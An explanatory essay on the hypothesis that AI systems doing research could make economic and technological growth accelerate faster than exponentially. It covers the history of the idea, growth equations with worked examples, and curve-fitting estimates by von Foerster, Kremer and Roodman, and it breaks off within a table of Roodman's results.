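# Machine Minds and the Nonlinear Acceleration of History

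## What the hypothesis says and what would count as acceleration

The nonlinear acceleration of history is the hypothesis that the pace of historical change will rise faster than exponentially once machines do a substantial part of the world's inventing. A machine mind here is an AI system, conscious or not, that does research or inventive work that would otherwise need a person.

The reasoning behind the hypothesis starts with population. For most of the human past, there were few people and change was very slow. More people meant more inventors, their inventions allowed the land to feed still more people, and change sped up. In the last century or so, this pattern reversed. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that women in most of the world now have fewer children while living standards rise. A richer world therefore no longer automatically produces more inventors.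 But it can build more computers, and if computers can run minds that invent, growth in output would again increase the number of inventors.

This account contains three claims:

1. The historical claim: over the long run, the rate of change has itself risen.
2. The causal claim: the growing number and ability of inventing minds drove that rise.
3. The machine claim: machine minds would renew or strengthen the same cause.

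Each claim can be true while the others are false. Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, makes the historical claim without the causal one. It traces a gradual acceleration back to the stone age, but credits it to many causes that reinforce one another, including capital, infrastructure, communications, the size of markets and institutions such as the corporation. Its main example is the threshing machine. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, but inventors made serious attempts only in the 1700s, and some of their machines bruised the grain or broke. Farmers did not adopt the machine widely until the mid-1800s, when machine shops could build it and railways could deliver it. Twice as many clever people in medieval England would still have lacked machine tools, good roads and investors. A defender of the causal claim can reply that people had to invent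 those things too, and much of the dispute depends on whether that reply is fair.

The causal claim needs more care because its wording assumes that growth has accelerated. Its core idea, that more minds produce faster invention, could be true even if growth were perfectly steady. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes models in which new ideas take more and more effort to find, so the population must grow exponentially just to keep economic growth exponential. In these models, inventors drive all progress but growth does not accelerate, which would explain why growth rates have not risen since 1880.

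The claim about machines does not depend on the claim about history. Even if trade and coal explain everything that happened before 2000, an AI system able to design a better AI system might still start a new kind of growth. Machines may also fail to add to the number of inventors, even if inventors drove all past acceleration, because AI systems prove poor at choosing what to try or because research has to wait for experiments that more thinking cannot speed up.

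### Where the idea came from

The American historian Henry Adams stated the historical claim in the first decade of the twentieth century, in the chapter *A Law of Acceleration*, which Standard Ebooks reprints. He measured progress by the world's coal output, and added that the number of minds "engaged in pursuing force" had grown from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay on his friend and colleague, Ulam (1958) recalled their conversation about ever faster technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers attribute the phrase to von Neumann, but it is unclear from Ulam's sentence which of them used it.

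The mathematician I. J. Good (1966) brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself and begin an "intelligence explosion". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) combined this argument with the idea of accelerating progress. He argued that technological progress had accelerated throughout the twentieth century and that greater-than-human intelligence would make it much faster still, a change he compared to the rise of human life on Earth.

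These authors did not all make the same claim. Good's argument uses no historical evidence. Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman intellect, and von Neumann's 1955 essay supports that reading. The essay, which Fortune republished in 2013 as *Can We Survive Technology*, is about "the accelerating industrial revolution" and the shortage of geographical and political room for it.

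### What to measure

Nobody can observe the pace of history directly, so researchers use indirect measures, which give different results. The usual ones are world population; gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year; income per person; total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital; and lists of dated turning points.

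Total world output accelerated gradually before about 1800, but income per person looks flat for thousands of years and then shoots up, which can suggest that nothing happened until the Industrial Revolution. Roots of Progress explains the difference with the Malthusian trap. When farming improved, more children survived, and the larger population consumed the extra output, so invention increased the number of people but hardly raised their incomes.

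World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and had fallen to about 1% half a century later, according to Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Yet gross world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by about 3.7% a year. In the United States, Roodman reports, growth in income per person has been remarkably steady since 1820, averaging 1.7% a year, while population growth fell from 2.9% in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Total American growth, the sum of the two rates, has therefore roughly halved, so neither income per person nor total output shows acceleration there.

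TFP comes closest to measuring technology itself, because it leaves out growth that comes from adding workers and machines. But calculating it requires data on labour and capital, which are scarcer for earlier periods. Roodman wanted a long series for productivity at the economic frontier, so he used income per person in France as a substitute.

A list of turning points, by contrast, can go back as far as anyone likes, but someone has to choose the dates, and another historian's choices could give a different law of acceleration. Roodman cites François Meyer, who in 1947 picked 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between these dates shrink from almost 4,000 years to about 1,650 and then to 650.

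The choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to accelerate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo points, the standard chess rating. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Counts of dollars and people are less ambiguous, but measures of machine ability share this problem, and a graph of AI capability may bend upwards because of the units chosen.

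### The growth equation

Most of the quantitative work on long-run acceleration uses one equation, or a close relative of it:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is the quantity of interest, such as GWP, and s is a constant. The scale exponent, B, sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the current level of y.

If B is 0, y to the power B is always 1, so the growth rate is s. This is exponential growth, with a constant percentage rate and a constant doubling time. If B is above 0, the percentage rate rises as y rises, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growth with a rising percentage rate is superexponential, and the kind that follows this equation with a positive B is hyperbolic. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the case B = 1, in which the growth rate is proportional to y. If B is negative, the percentage growth rate falls as y rises.

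Adams's coal example shows why the definitions matter. World coal output doubled about every ten years from 1840 to 1900. This growth was fast, but only exponential. The acceleration in his law came from the longer doubling times he supposed for earlier periods, perhaps twenty-five or fifty years for the eighteenth century, and he admitted that on this point "theory may assume what it likes".

To illustrate the effect of B, suppose output starts out growing at 3% a year, compounded continuously. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power B. The middle column uses B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for world output.

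| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by | 1 | about 1.46 | 2 |
| First doubling takes | 23 years | 19 years | 17 years |
| Second doubling takes | 23 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| Third doubling takes | 23 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| Growth rate after three doublings | 3% | about 9.4% | 24% |
| The formula reaches infinity after | never | about 61 years | about 33 years |

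The last row follows from the rows above it. When B is positive, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time. With B = 1, the doublings take roughly 16.7 years, 8.3, 4.2 and so on, which sum to 33.3. In general, the formula gives an infinite value after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the current growth rate. With g at 3%, that is about 61 years for B = 0.55 and about 33 years for B = 1. Mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity.

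No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the formula must fail before the date arrives. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field takes the infinity literally. A hyperbolic curve can still be the best description of a long stretch of growth, just as an exponential describes bacteria well until the dish fills up.

Superexponential growth also does not have to end in a singularity. Ord's simplest example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues, the growth rate rises for ever, but the quantity is still finite at every date. The equation above excludes this possibility because any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date. Evidence that growth rates are rising is therefore not evidence for a singularity.

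S-shaped growth, typically modeled by the logistic curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off below a ceiling. In logistic growth, the growth rate is proportional to the share of the ceiling that remains, so at half the ceiling it has fallen to half its original value. Ord points out that a superexponential curve can level off in a similar way. Early on, a curve with a distant ceiling is practically indistinguishable from one with no ceiling.

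The value of B also depends on what y measures. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) compares two hyperbolic curves over the years 1 to 1973 and finds that world population follows the curve with B = 1, while the curve with B = 0.5 better describes world output. These results are compatible because output on these curves doubles twice in the time population takes to double, so each doubling of output goes with a smaller rise in the growth rate than each doubling of population.

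### A jump, a faster rate and a rising rate

People use the word "acceleration" for three different events. One is a single jump in the level of output. Suppose an economy growing at 3% a year adopts an invention that makes everything 20% more productive. Growth rises while the invention spreads and then returns to 3%, but the economy stays about six years ahead of where it would have been.

Now suppose that the invention makes research permanently easier and growth settles at 6%. Output then doubles about every 12 years instead of every 23, and over a century it grows about 400-fold instead of 20-fold. Even a change this large would be a one-time rise in the growth rate, with exponential growth before and after.

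The hypothesis in full requires more than either: a growth rate that keeps rising, so that doubling times keep shrinking.

Historical data do not easily separate these cases. Roots of Progress quotes a calculation by the economist Paul Romer. If income per person had grown at 2% a year for a thousand years and reached $40,000 in the year 2000, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000. No one could have survived on that, so growth must have been slower in the past. But the calculation is as consistent with one large step in the growth rate as with a continuous climb. In *Superexponential*, Roodman (2020) asks whether growth has been exponential with occasional steps in the rate, or superexponential.

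The same ambiguity applies to machine minds. Ord introduces the term "generation time" for the length of one cycle in which an AI system helps produce a better one. He thinks it very unlikely that this time can fall to zero, since designing chips, training models and running tests all take some minimum period. On the path he finds plausible, progress begins as an exponential at human speed. The growth rate climbs as machines take over the work and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, progress continues as a much faster exponential and eventually levels off. An observer in the climbing phase would correctly see superexponential growth, but the lasting result would be a one-off rise in the growth rate followed by a plateau.

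### What would tell for and against each claim

The best evidence for the historical claim would be several measures that grow faster as they get larger and do not depend on the same guesses. Roots of Progress estimates that world output grew by less than 0.01% a year in the stone age, less than 1% after people began farming and several percent after industrialisation, but concedes that most of the early figures are reconstructed from scant evidence. Long periods in which the economy grows but its growth rate does not rise would be evidence against the claim, and American income has grown steadily for two centuries. Roodman replies that economic theory easily explains acceleration but explains constant growth only by assuming it, so the steady period may be the temporary deviation. That is possible, but the claim is hard to refute if two centuries of the best data can be treated as an exception.

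The fact that population and technology rose together does not establish the causal claim, because better technology also feeds more people. Better evidence comes from cases where the number of inventors, or their contact with one another, changed for an unrelated reason. The claim is stronger if isolated or depleted groups fell behind, and weaker if invention took off where institutions or energy supplies changed but the number of minds did not. A research workforce that multiplies while the growth rate stays flat is evidence against only the simple version of the claim, in which twice the inventors means twice the growth rate. Models in which ideas become harder to find predict this result.

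Vinge offered some signs to watch for in judging the machine claim. If a singularity was coming, automation would replace higher and higher level jobs and new ideas would spread ever faster. If not, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of design. He also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has about four years left. These signs are weak tests of a rising growth rate, since a jump in level alone would also bring automation of skilled jobs.

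A stronger test would hold outside inputs fixed. Machine minds would be supplying the acceleration themselves if the growth rate of technology kept rising without more researchers or computing power from outside, but not if it rose only as fast as spending. Even so, Ord warns that no finite record of returns can show whether a process will eventually explode. He proposes that leading AI companies report their generation times. If generation time stopped falling, that would rule out a true singularity, and progress could keep accelerating only if each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the one before.

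## Why more inventors can mean faster and faster growth

A machine can work in only one factory at a time, but every factory can use the same design at once. Economists call ideas non-rival because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. As Roodman recounts, the economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, and that everyone can benefit from what each of them discovers.

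Paul Romer built non-rival ideas into growth theory in 1990. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains the reasoning with a thought experiment. If every factory in the economy were copied, along with its workers, output would double, because the copies could use the same designs as the originals. If the level of technology also doubled, each factory would become more productive, so output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

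Increasing returns speed up growth only if more output also leads to more inputs. Davidson calls such inputs accumulable. Machines are accumulable because people can use output to build more of them. People were accumulable too, when more food meant more surviving children.

Roodman also recounts a related point that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made in 1960. If two separate populations each grow at 1% a year, their total grows at 1% a year, whether or not they ever meet. Exponential growth therefore requires no contact between people. For the growth rate to rise with the size of the whole population, people must interact in some way, such as by copying each other's inventions.

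### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined non-rival ideas with the Malthusian trap. Let A stand for technology and P for population. If each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use it, then technology grows in proportion to the number of people:

growth rate of A = g × P

Here g is a constant. The other half of the model describes food production. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that output equals A × P^0.5. Output per person is then A divided by P^0.5. Because the Malthusian trap keeps this at subsistence level, P is proportional to A squared, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 2% more people.

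Putting the two halves together gives:

growth rate of P = 2 × growth rate of A = 2g × P

This is the growth equation with B = 1. A different exponent on labour would change the 2, but B would stay the same.

Growth keeps accelerating only if ideas spread between places and better technology leads to more people. If each valley had to invent everything for itself, its growth rate would depend on its own population, not the world's. If better technology did not lead to more people, a large population would still grow its technology quickly, but the growth rate would never rise.

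Kremer adapted his model from one that the economist Ronald Lee published in 1988, and Roodman's comparison of the two shows that the outcome depends heavily on the exact formula. In Lee's version, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology, so growth can still become faster and faster, but the model never reaches infinity at a finite date. The feedback between people and ideas is enough to produce acceleration, but the singularity results from Kremer's choice of formula.

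### When ideas get harder to find

Kremer's equation assumes that one inventor raises technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Economists now often use a more flexible formula, the idea production function:

improvement in A per year = c × L^λ × A^φ

L is research effort and c is a constant. Lambda (λ) measures how much extra effort adds. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. Phi (φ) measures how existing technology affects further discovery. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

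growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(φ − 1)

Kremer's equation is the case where λ and φ are both 1. If φ is 0, a constant research workforce adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If φ is negative, even the absolute amount shrinks. Aggregate American data since 1930 imply a φ of about −2.1, according to Roodman's conversion of estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

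Growth can still accelerate while ideas get harder to find, provided that research effort rises fast enough. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by k percent. L is then proportional to A^k, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λk + φ − 1). The growth rate rises over time if

λ × k > 1 − φ

In the farming example above, k was 2. With that value and a λ of 1, growth is superexponential for any φ above −1. Growth could speed up even if each advance were harder to find than the last, because each advance would feed so many more inventors.

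Davidson dates the end of this feedback to about 1880, when families in richer countries began having fewer children even as incomes rose. In the formula, k fell to 0. Research effort could still grow, but at a rate n that no longer depended on output. Growth then settles down. If technology temporarily grows too fast, ideas become harder to find faster than researchers multiply, and growth slows. If technology grows too slowly, the reverse happens. The economist Charles Jones worked out the resting point in 1995:

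growth rate of A = λ × n ÷ (1 − φ)

If λ is 1, φ is −2 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 1% a year. A one-time doubling of the research workforce would speed up this growth for a while and leave technology permanently more advanced, but the growth rate would return to 1%.

This theory also limits how fast a human economy can grow in the long run, because people can multiply only so quickly. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review from the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that output should grow at about 1.5 times the rate of population. Their own equations seem to give a looser limit, since their formula puts capital growth at about 2.4 times population growth, and output grows as fast as capital in a steady state. They use λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8, far from the American estimate of φ = −2.1. But the limit depends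 on λ ÷ (1 − φ), and the two sets of values are closer on that ratio, which is 1 with theirs and about 0.32 with λ = 1 and φ = −2.1.

Steady growth is hard to explain without population growth. Davidson found that most theories that explain it by forces within the economy need some parameter to equal one exact value, and that with a slightly different value, growth heads towards infinity or zero. One exception is Pietro Peretto's 2020 model, in which new firms keep growth steady by spreading research money more thinly. But the model implies that firms multiply faster than people, and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth. If so, growth in income per person should slow this century as population growth slows, unless something other than people can supply the research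 effort.

### Machines that improve their own software

Machine minds could make research effort respond to technology again. The simplest case involves only software. Suppose the world's stock of chips stays the same, and A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many machine researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, which makes k equal to 1. The condition for superexponential growth becomes

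λ > 1 − φ

This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion written as an equation, and the outcome depends entirely on the strength of the loop. If λ is 1 and φ is 0.2, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings take less than eight years in total. If φ is −0.2 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and if the first again takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half years.

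With the economy-wide φ of −2.1, the explosion would end almost at once, since each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. But software research may not match the economy-wide average, so researchers have to measure the software loop separately. λ also may not be close to 1, because thousands of copies of one AI system may pursue the same ideas, and the chips that run them must also run their experiments.

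### Machines that build more machines

The condition is much easier to meet if machines do all the work of production as well as research, so that extra output buys extra machines. Let K be the number of machines and let output be

Y = A × K

If the economy spends a constant share s of its output on new machines, then

growth rate of K = s × A

The machines also do the research, so K replaces L in the idea production function:

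improvement in A per year = c × K^λ × A^φ

The number of machines increases by s × A × K each year. Dividing the yearly improvement in technology by this increase gives the improvement per extra machine:

improvement in A per extra machine = (c ÷ s) × K^(λ − 1) × A^(φ − 1)

Adding up these improvements as K grows (by integrating, in the language of calculus) gives a simple relationship. Once the stock of machines is much larger than it was at the start, A^(2 − φ) is proportional to K^λ. So A is proportional to K^(λ ÷ (2 − φ)), and because machines grow at the rate s × A,

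growth rate of K is proportional to K^(λ ÷ (2 − φ))

The exponent is the scale exponent B, measured on the stock of machines, and it is positive for every φ below 2, no matter how negative φ is. Even if technology stood still, the machines would multiply exponentially, because twice as many machines would produce twice as much output and buy twice as many new machines. Any improvement in technology raises that exponential rate. When new ideas are harder to find, the growth rate rises more slowly, but it does not fall.

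With λ = 1 and φ = −2.1, B is 1 ÷ 4.1, or about 0.24, so each doubling of the stock of machines raises its growth rate by about 18%. This growth is superexponential, but it need not be fast. If the stock started growing at 3% a year, it would take nearly 14 doublings, and more than 120 years, to reach 30% a year. If it started at 10%, it would take about 27 years. The starting rate matters as much as the exponent, and it depends on how cheaply machines can do what people now do.

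Several assumptions carry the result:

- Machines can do every necessary task. If people still have to do some of them, those tasks may hold back everything else, the problem of weak links that Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, analyse.
- Doubling the machines doubles output, so land, energy and minerals never run short.
- The economy keeps reinvesting the same share of output, and new machines arrive without long delays and faster than old ones wear out.
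- φ stays the same while the stock of machines grows many thousands of times over, and research never has to wait for slow experiments.

Erdil and Besiroglu relax the assumption about land and energy. They let output equal A × K^β, where a β below 1 means that some fixed input makes each additional machine less useful. Growth is then superexponential if

λ ÷ (1 − φ) + β > 1

The first term is about 0.32 on the American estimate, so β must exceed 0.68. Growth can therefore still accelerate with a fair amount of scarcity, but not an unlimited amount. Long delays in investment matter less in these calculations, because they lower the growth rate without removing the feedback.

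Roodman reached an equivalent condition by asking whether an economy that produces its own inputs can stand still. His model combines technology, capital, population and human capital (skills and education) with a fixed supply of natural resources. The economy reinvests output in every input except natural resources, and part of each stock wears out or dies off every year. If doubling the ordinary inputs doubles output, standing still is unstable whatever the value of φ. If fixed resources have a weight of 0.1 in production, it is unstable for any φ above −9. Roodman estimates φ at −3 for the United States when he measures research by spending, which is well above −9.

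Steady growth is just as hard to reach in Roodman's model, where the economy typically either explodes or decays. In two simulations, population starts at 1, and every other input starts at 0.03117 in the first and 0.03107 in the second. The economy escapes poverty and explodes around 1800 in the first simulation but sinks back in the second. Roodman chose the higher starting value so that the explosion would come at about that date.

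The table uses the weights in Roodman's example to compare the past with a future economy run by machines. Capital, population and human capital each have a weight of 0.3. The table adds up the weights of the inputs that output can increase, then adds 0.32 for technology. A total above 1 means superexponential growth.

| Period | Inputs that output can increase | Total | Growth accelerates? |
|---|---|---|---|
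| Before about 1880 | capital, people, skills | 0.9 + 0.32 = 1.22 | yes |
| Since about 1880 | capital, skills | 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92 | no |
| With machine minds | capital, machine workers, their skills | 0.9 + 0.32 = 1.22 | yes |

The pattern fits history, but Roodman chose the weights for illustration, and the 0.32 comes from modern American data that may not apply to medieval farming. The modern total is also close to 1. Davidson argues that smaller families would have ended the acceleration even if research had run into much weaker diminishing returns. This holds by a wide margin if capital is the only input that output can still increase, since the total is then 0.62. If skills count too, raising the 0.32 to just over 0.40 would make the model predict acceleration in a century that had none. Skills can arguably be left out, because people can't keep adding years of school indefinitely.

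Davidson allows that the acceleration may instead have ended because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. If so, machine workers would be a less certain way to restart it.

### From equations to forecasts

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson made an early attempt to quantify the economic effects of machine workers in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his model, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, which makes workers more productive and raises wages. Later they take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth in the model rises from 4.3% a year to on the order of 40%, roughly the rate at which computing power was improving. Because Hanson takes technical progress as given, his model describes a very large step in the growth rate and does not require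 machines to make any discoveries.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer three arguments of their own for "explosive growth", by which they mean GWP growth of more than 30% a year. The arguments correspond to the three meanings of acceleration: a rising growth rate, a higher growth rate and a jump in the level of output.

They argue that the growth rate would keep rising because of the feedback between machines and ideas described above. To argue for a higher but constant rate, they assume no technological progress and ask how fast an economy could grow just by building machine workers. That depends on what each worker costs. They estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 calculations a second, or about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. The economy could then grow by 30% a year if it saved 20% of its output, or 40% of its output if the equipment wore out quickly. But if the brain does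 ten times as many calculations, growth falls to about 6% at a 20% saving rate. Cheaper chips would raise that figure over time, while the cost of robot bodies, which the estimate leaves out, would lower it.

The jump in the level of output could happen even if machines never did every task. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, people still do 10% of tasks and output rises 100-fold. That would mean explosive growth only if it happened quickly, because a 100-fold increase spread over more than about 17 years averages less than 30% a year. The example also assumes unlimited machine labour for the automated tasks, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

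Davidson reaches a more cautious forecast from similar models. He puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more, based on at least a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and at least a one in three chance that it then produces such growth. Economists in a survey he cites expected income per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year to 2100, and all of them were at least 90% confident that the average would stay below 5%. Davidson objects that the survey gave them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI. He partly accepts a different objection, which is that the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic data and did not find them. Davidson takes this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would arrive within about 20 years of his 2021 report.

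Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the chance that each of nine obstacles would prevent explosive growth once AI can do most or all human work. They use verbal ratings with defined ranges. "Unlikely" means 10–33%, and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

| Obstacle | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | unlikely | Huge gains tempt countries to defect. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and smugglers took it abroad anyway. |
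| Scarce land, energy or capital | unlikely | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold. |
| Slow automation | unlikely | The last tasks to go would release the largest gains. |
| Difficulty in making AI reliable and controllable | unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks. |
| Faulty economic statistics | unlikely | Official output figures show little consistent bias. |
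| Harder research than expected | very unlikely | More machine workers could raise output without new ideas. |
| Preference for human services | very unlikely | Output could rise about eightfold even if people reserved a quarter of tasks for humans. |
| Past inventions did not speed up growth | very unlikely | None of them turned labour into something that output can buy. |
| Physical limits | very unlikely | The economy is still far from them. |

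Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if such AI arrives, which on their scale means 33–66%. Taking the middle of the range for each obstacle's rating and treating the obstacles as independent gives only about a 24% chance that none of them blocks explosive growth. Their estimate is higher because they expect the obstacles to be correlated. If intelligence turns out to be very powerful, machine minds could find ways around several bottlenecks at once. That is plausible, but the forecast then depends on a judgment about how useful intelligence is, which the growth models do not provide.

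### More minds, faster minds and better minds

In the equations, researchers are interchangeable units of effort, which works well for modeling an increase in the number of minds. If λ is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the rate of discovery, because many of them duplicate one another's work.

Speeding up researchers, unlike adding more of them, creates no extra duplication, so a team that thinks and works four times as fast makes discoveries four times as fast. The equations can represent this by running the research process on a faster clock. But the outside world does not speed up. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for crystals to grow or patients to recover, even infinitely fast thinking can at most double the project's pace.

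The formula has no obvious way to represent better minds. A more able researcher could count as several ordinary ones, which may be close enough for routine work. This approximation fails when the better mind finds something that no number of ordinary minds would have found. More able researchers might also change λ, by choosing projects that overlap less, or φ, by finding promising ideas that human researchers overlook. The growth models hold both numbers constant, so they could be wrong in either direction about the most important effect of machine minds.

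AI could improve the quality of the workforce even without superhuman ability. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a company could copy its best-performing AI system, whereas an employer of humans has to hire people of widely varying talent. They leave open how much economic value minds beyond the human range would have. Their rough guess is that a brain twice as large might be worth four times as much, though they warn that this could be quite naive.

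## Curves fitted to world population and output

How the growth equation behaves depends on whether B is above zero, which theory alone cannot settle. Researchers have estimated B by fitting curves to thousands of years of data on population and output, and all their estimates are positive. The fitted curves imply that population or output should reach infinity in this century or the next, but the best known of the predicted dates has now passed.

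### A date for infinite population

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began by contrasting people with other species. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their population growth slows as their numbers rise. People can communicate and form coalitions, so in the extreme case humanity would act like one player in a game against nature. Every extra person would make that player stronger, and the growth rate would rise with population.

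To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy the others. They fitted a curve by least squares, which means choosing the curve that makes the squared gaps between it and the data as small as possible. The result was

population = 179 billion ÷ T^0.99

where T is the number of years left until late 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. In the growth equation, this corresponds to a B of about 1.01, almost exactly Kremer's case. The typical gap between the curve and the data was about 7%.

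The population curve fitted by von Foerster and colleagues reaches infinity at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. They meant the calculation seriously but the exact day as a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. They estimated that Charlemagne, using the same method and the evidence available in his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backwards, the curve gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago, but it doesn't fall to one person until about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

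The close fit is weaker evidence for the date than it looks. Roodman suspects that the three researchers first chose the date somewhat informally, because once the date is fixed, the rest of the curve becomes a straight line on logarithmic paper. Measuring time backwards from a chosen end date also spreads out the most recent points and squeezes the early ones together, so choosing the date helps straighten the line.

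Kremer avoided this problem by leaving out the date. He tested the growth equation directly by examining how the growth rate between each population estimate and the next depended on the population at the start of the interval. His series went back to one million BC, and he usually assumed that incomes stayed at subsistence level, so that he could use population to represent the whole economy.

Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for the data up to 1960, with a standard error of 0.112, which gives a 95% range of about 1.00 to 1.44. Exponential growth (B = 0) is far outside that range, and a growth rate exactly proportional to population (B = 1) is at its lower edge. In another regression, Kremer estimated B at 1.03.

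### Why Roodman put chance into the model

Least squares handles shocks poorly. Kremer's method accounts for the population at the start of each interval but treats anything unexpected during the interval as an error added at the end. In reality, a plague early in a 500-year interval would leave fewer people to have children and ideas for the rest of it.

Suppose that B is 0.55 and output is on course to reach infinity in 1,000 years. A disaster that destroys 10% of output also lowers the growth rate by almost 6%, so the economy keeps falling further behind its old path, which delays the date of infinity by about 60 years. The effects of good luck compound in the same way. The possible outcomes are therefore lopsided, with output taking off very early in a few of them. Least squares, however, assumes errors of a moderate and constant size.

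The uneven spacing of the data makes this worse. In Roodman's data, the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. Least squares uses the same rule for growth over intervals of any length. But a rule for growth over five years, applied twice, gives a different rule for growth over ten years, because a shock in the first five years affects growth in the next five.

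Roodman instead used stochastic calculus, a branch of mathematics that economists use to price financial options. In his model, output changes at every instant through reinvestment, decay at a small constant rate, and random shocks. Reinvestment follows the growth equation. The shocks add up over any length of time, so the same model applies to a decade and to a millennium. The main compromise is the formula for the size of the shocks, which Roodman chose because it makes the equation solvable. He accepts that it may not match how random history has been.

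He also compared the two methods on simulated histories in which the true value of B was 0.552. The estimates from his method had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.136 for least squares. As he says, theory guaranteed that his method would be more precise, since the simulated histories came from his own model. The test shows how much more precise it is when the model is correct, but not whether real history follows the model.

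### Infinity in 2047

Roodman applied the model to gross world product (GWP), which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. In 1990 dollars, his preferred series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He left out earlier dates because the figures for them are even more speculative and because language, which lets ideas spread faster than genes, appeared only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

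His estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulated histories continuing from 2019 reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of about 16 years either way. The calculated chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69, assuming the equation is correct and will stay correct. The chance that the equation is wrong is vastly larger, so this probability is almost useless for predicting the real future.

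Roodman also converted B into an estimate of φ, the effect of existing technology on further discovery. When research effort is measured by spending, φ is about 0.2 (standard error 0.18), compared with −3 for the United States since 1930. This implies that a given amount of spending bought roughly the same absolute improvement in technology throughout history, or slightly more as technology advanced. Roodman sees no clear long-run trend in how hard ideas are to find, though they may have become much harder to find recently. The estimate of φ is less certain than B itself because the conversion relies on several simplifying assumptions about how the economy combines its inputs.

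### How much the result depends on the data

Roodman repeated the estimate with different starting dates and with either annual or ten-yearly figures for the years after 1950. He prefers the ten-yearly figures because annual data include booms and slumps that soon reverse, which could make growth look less self-reinforcing than it is.

| Data used | B | Median date of infinity, starting from 2019 | Chance of never reaching infinity, starting from the first date |
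|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | almost 0 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |

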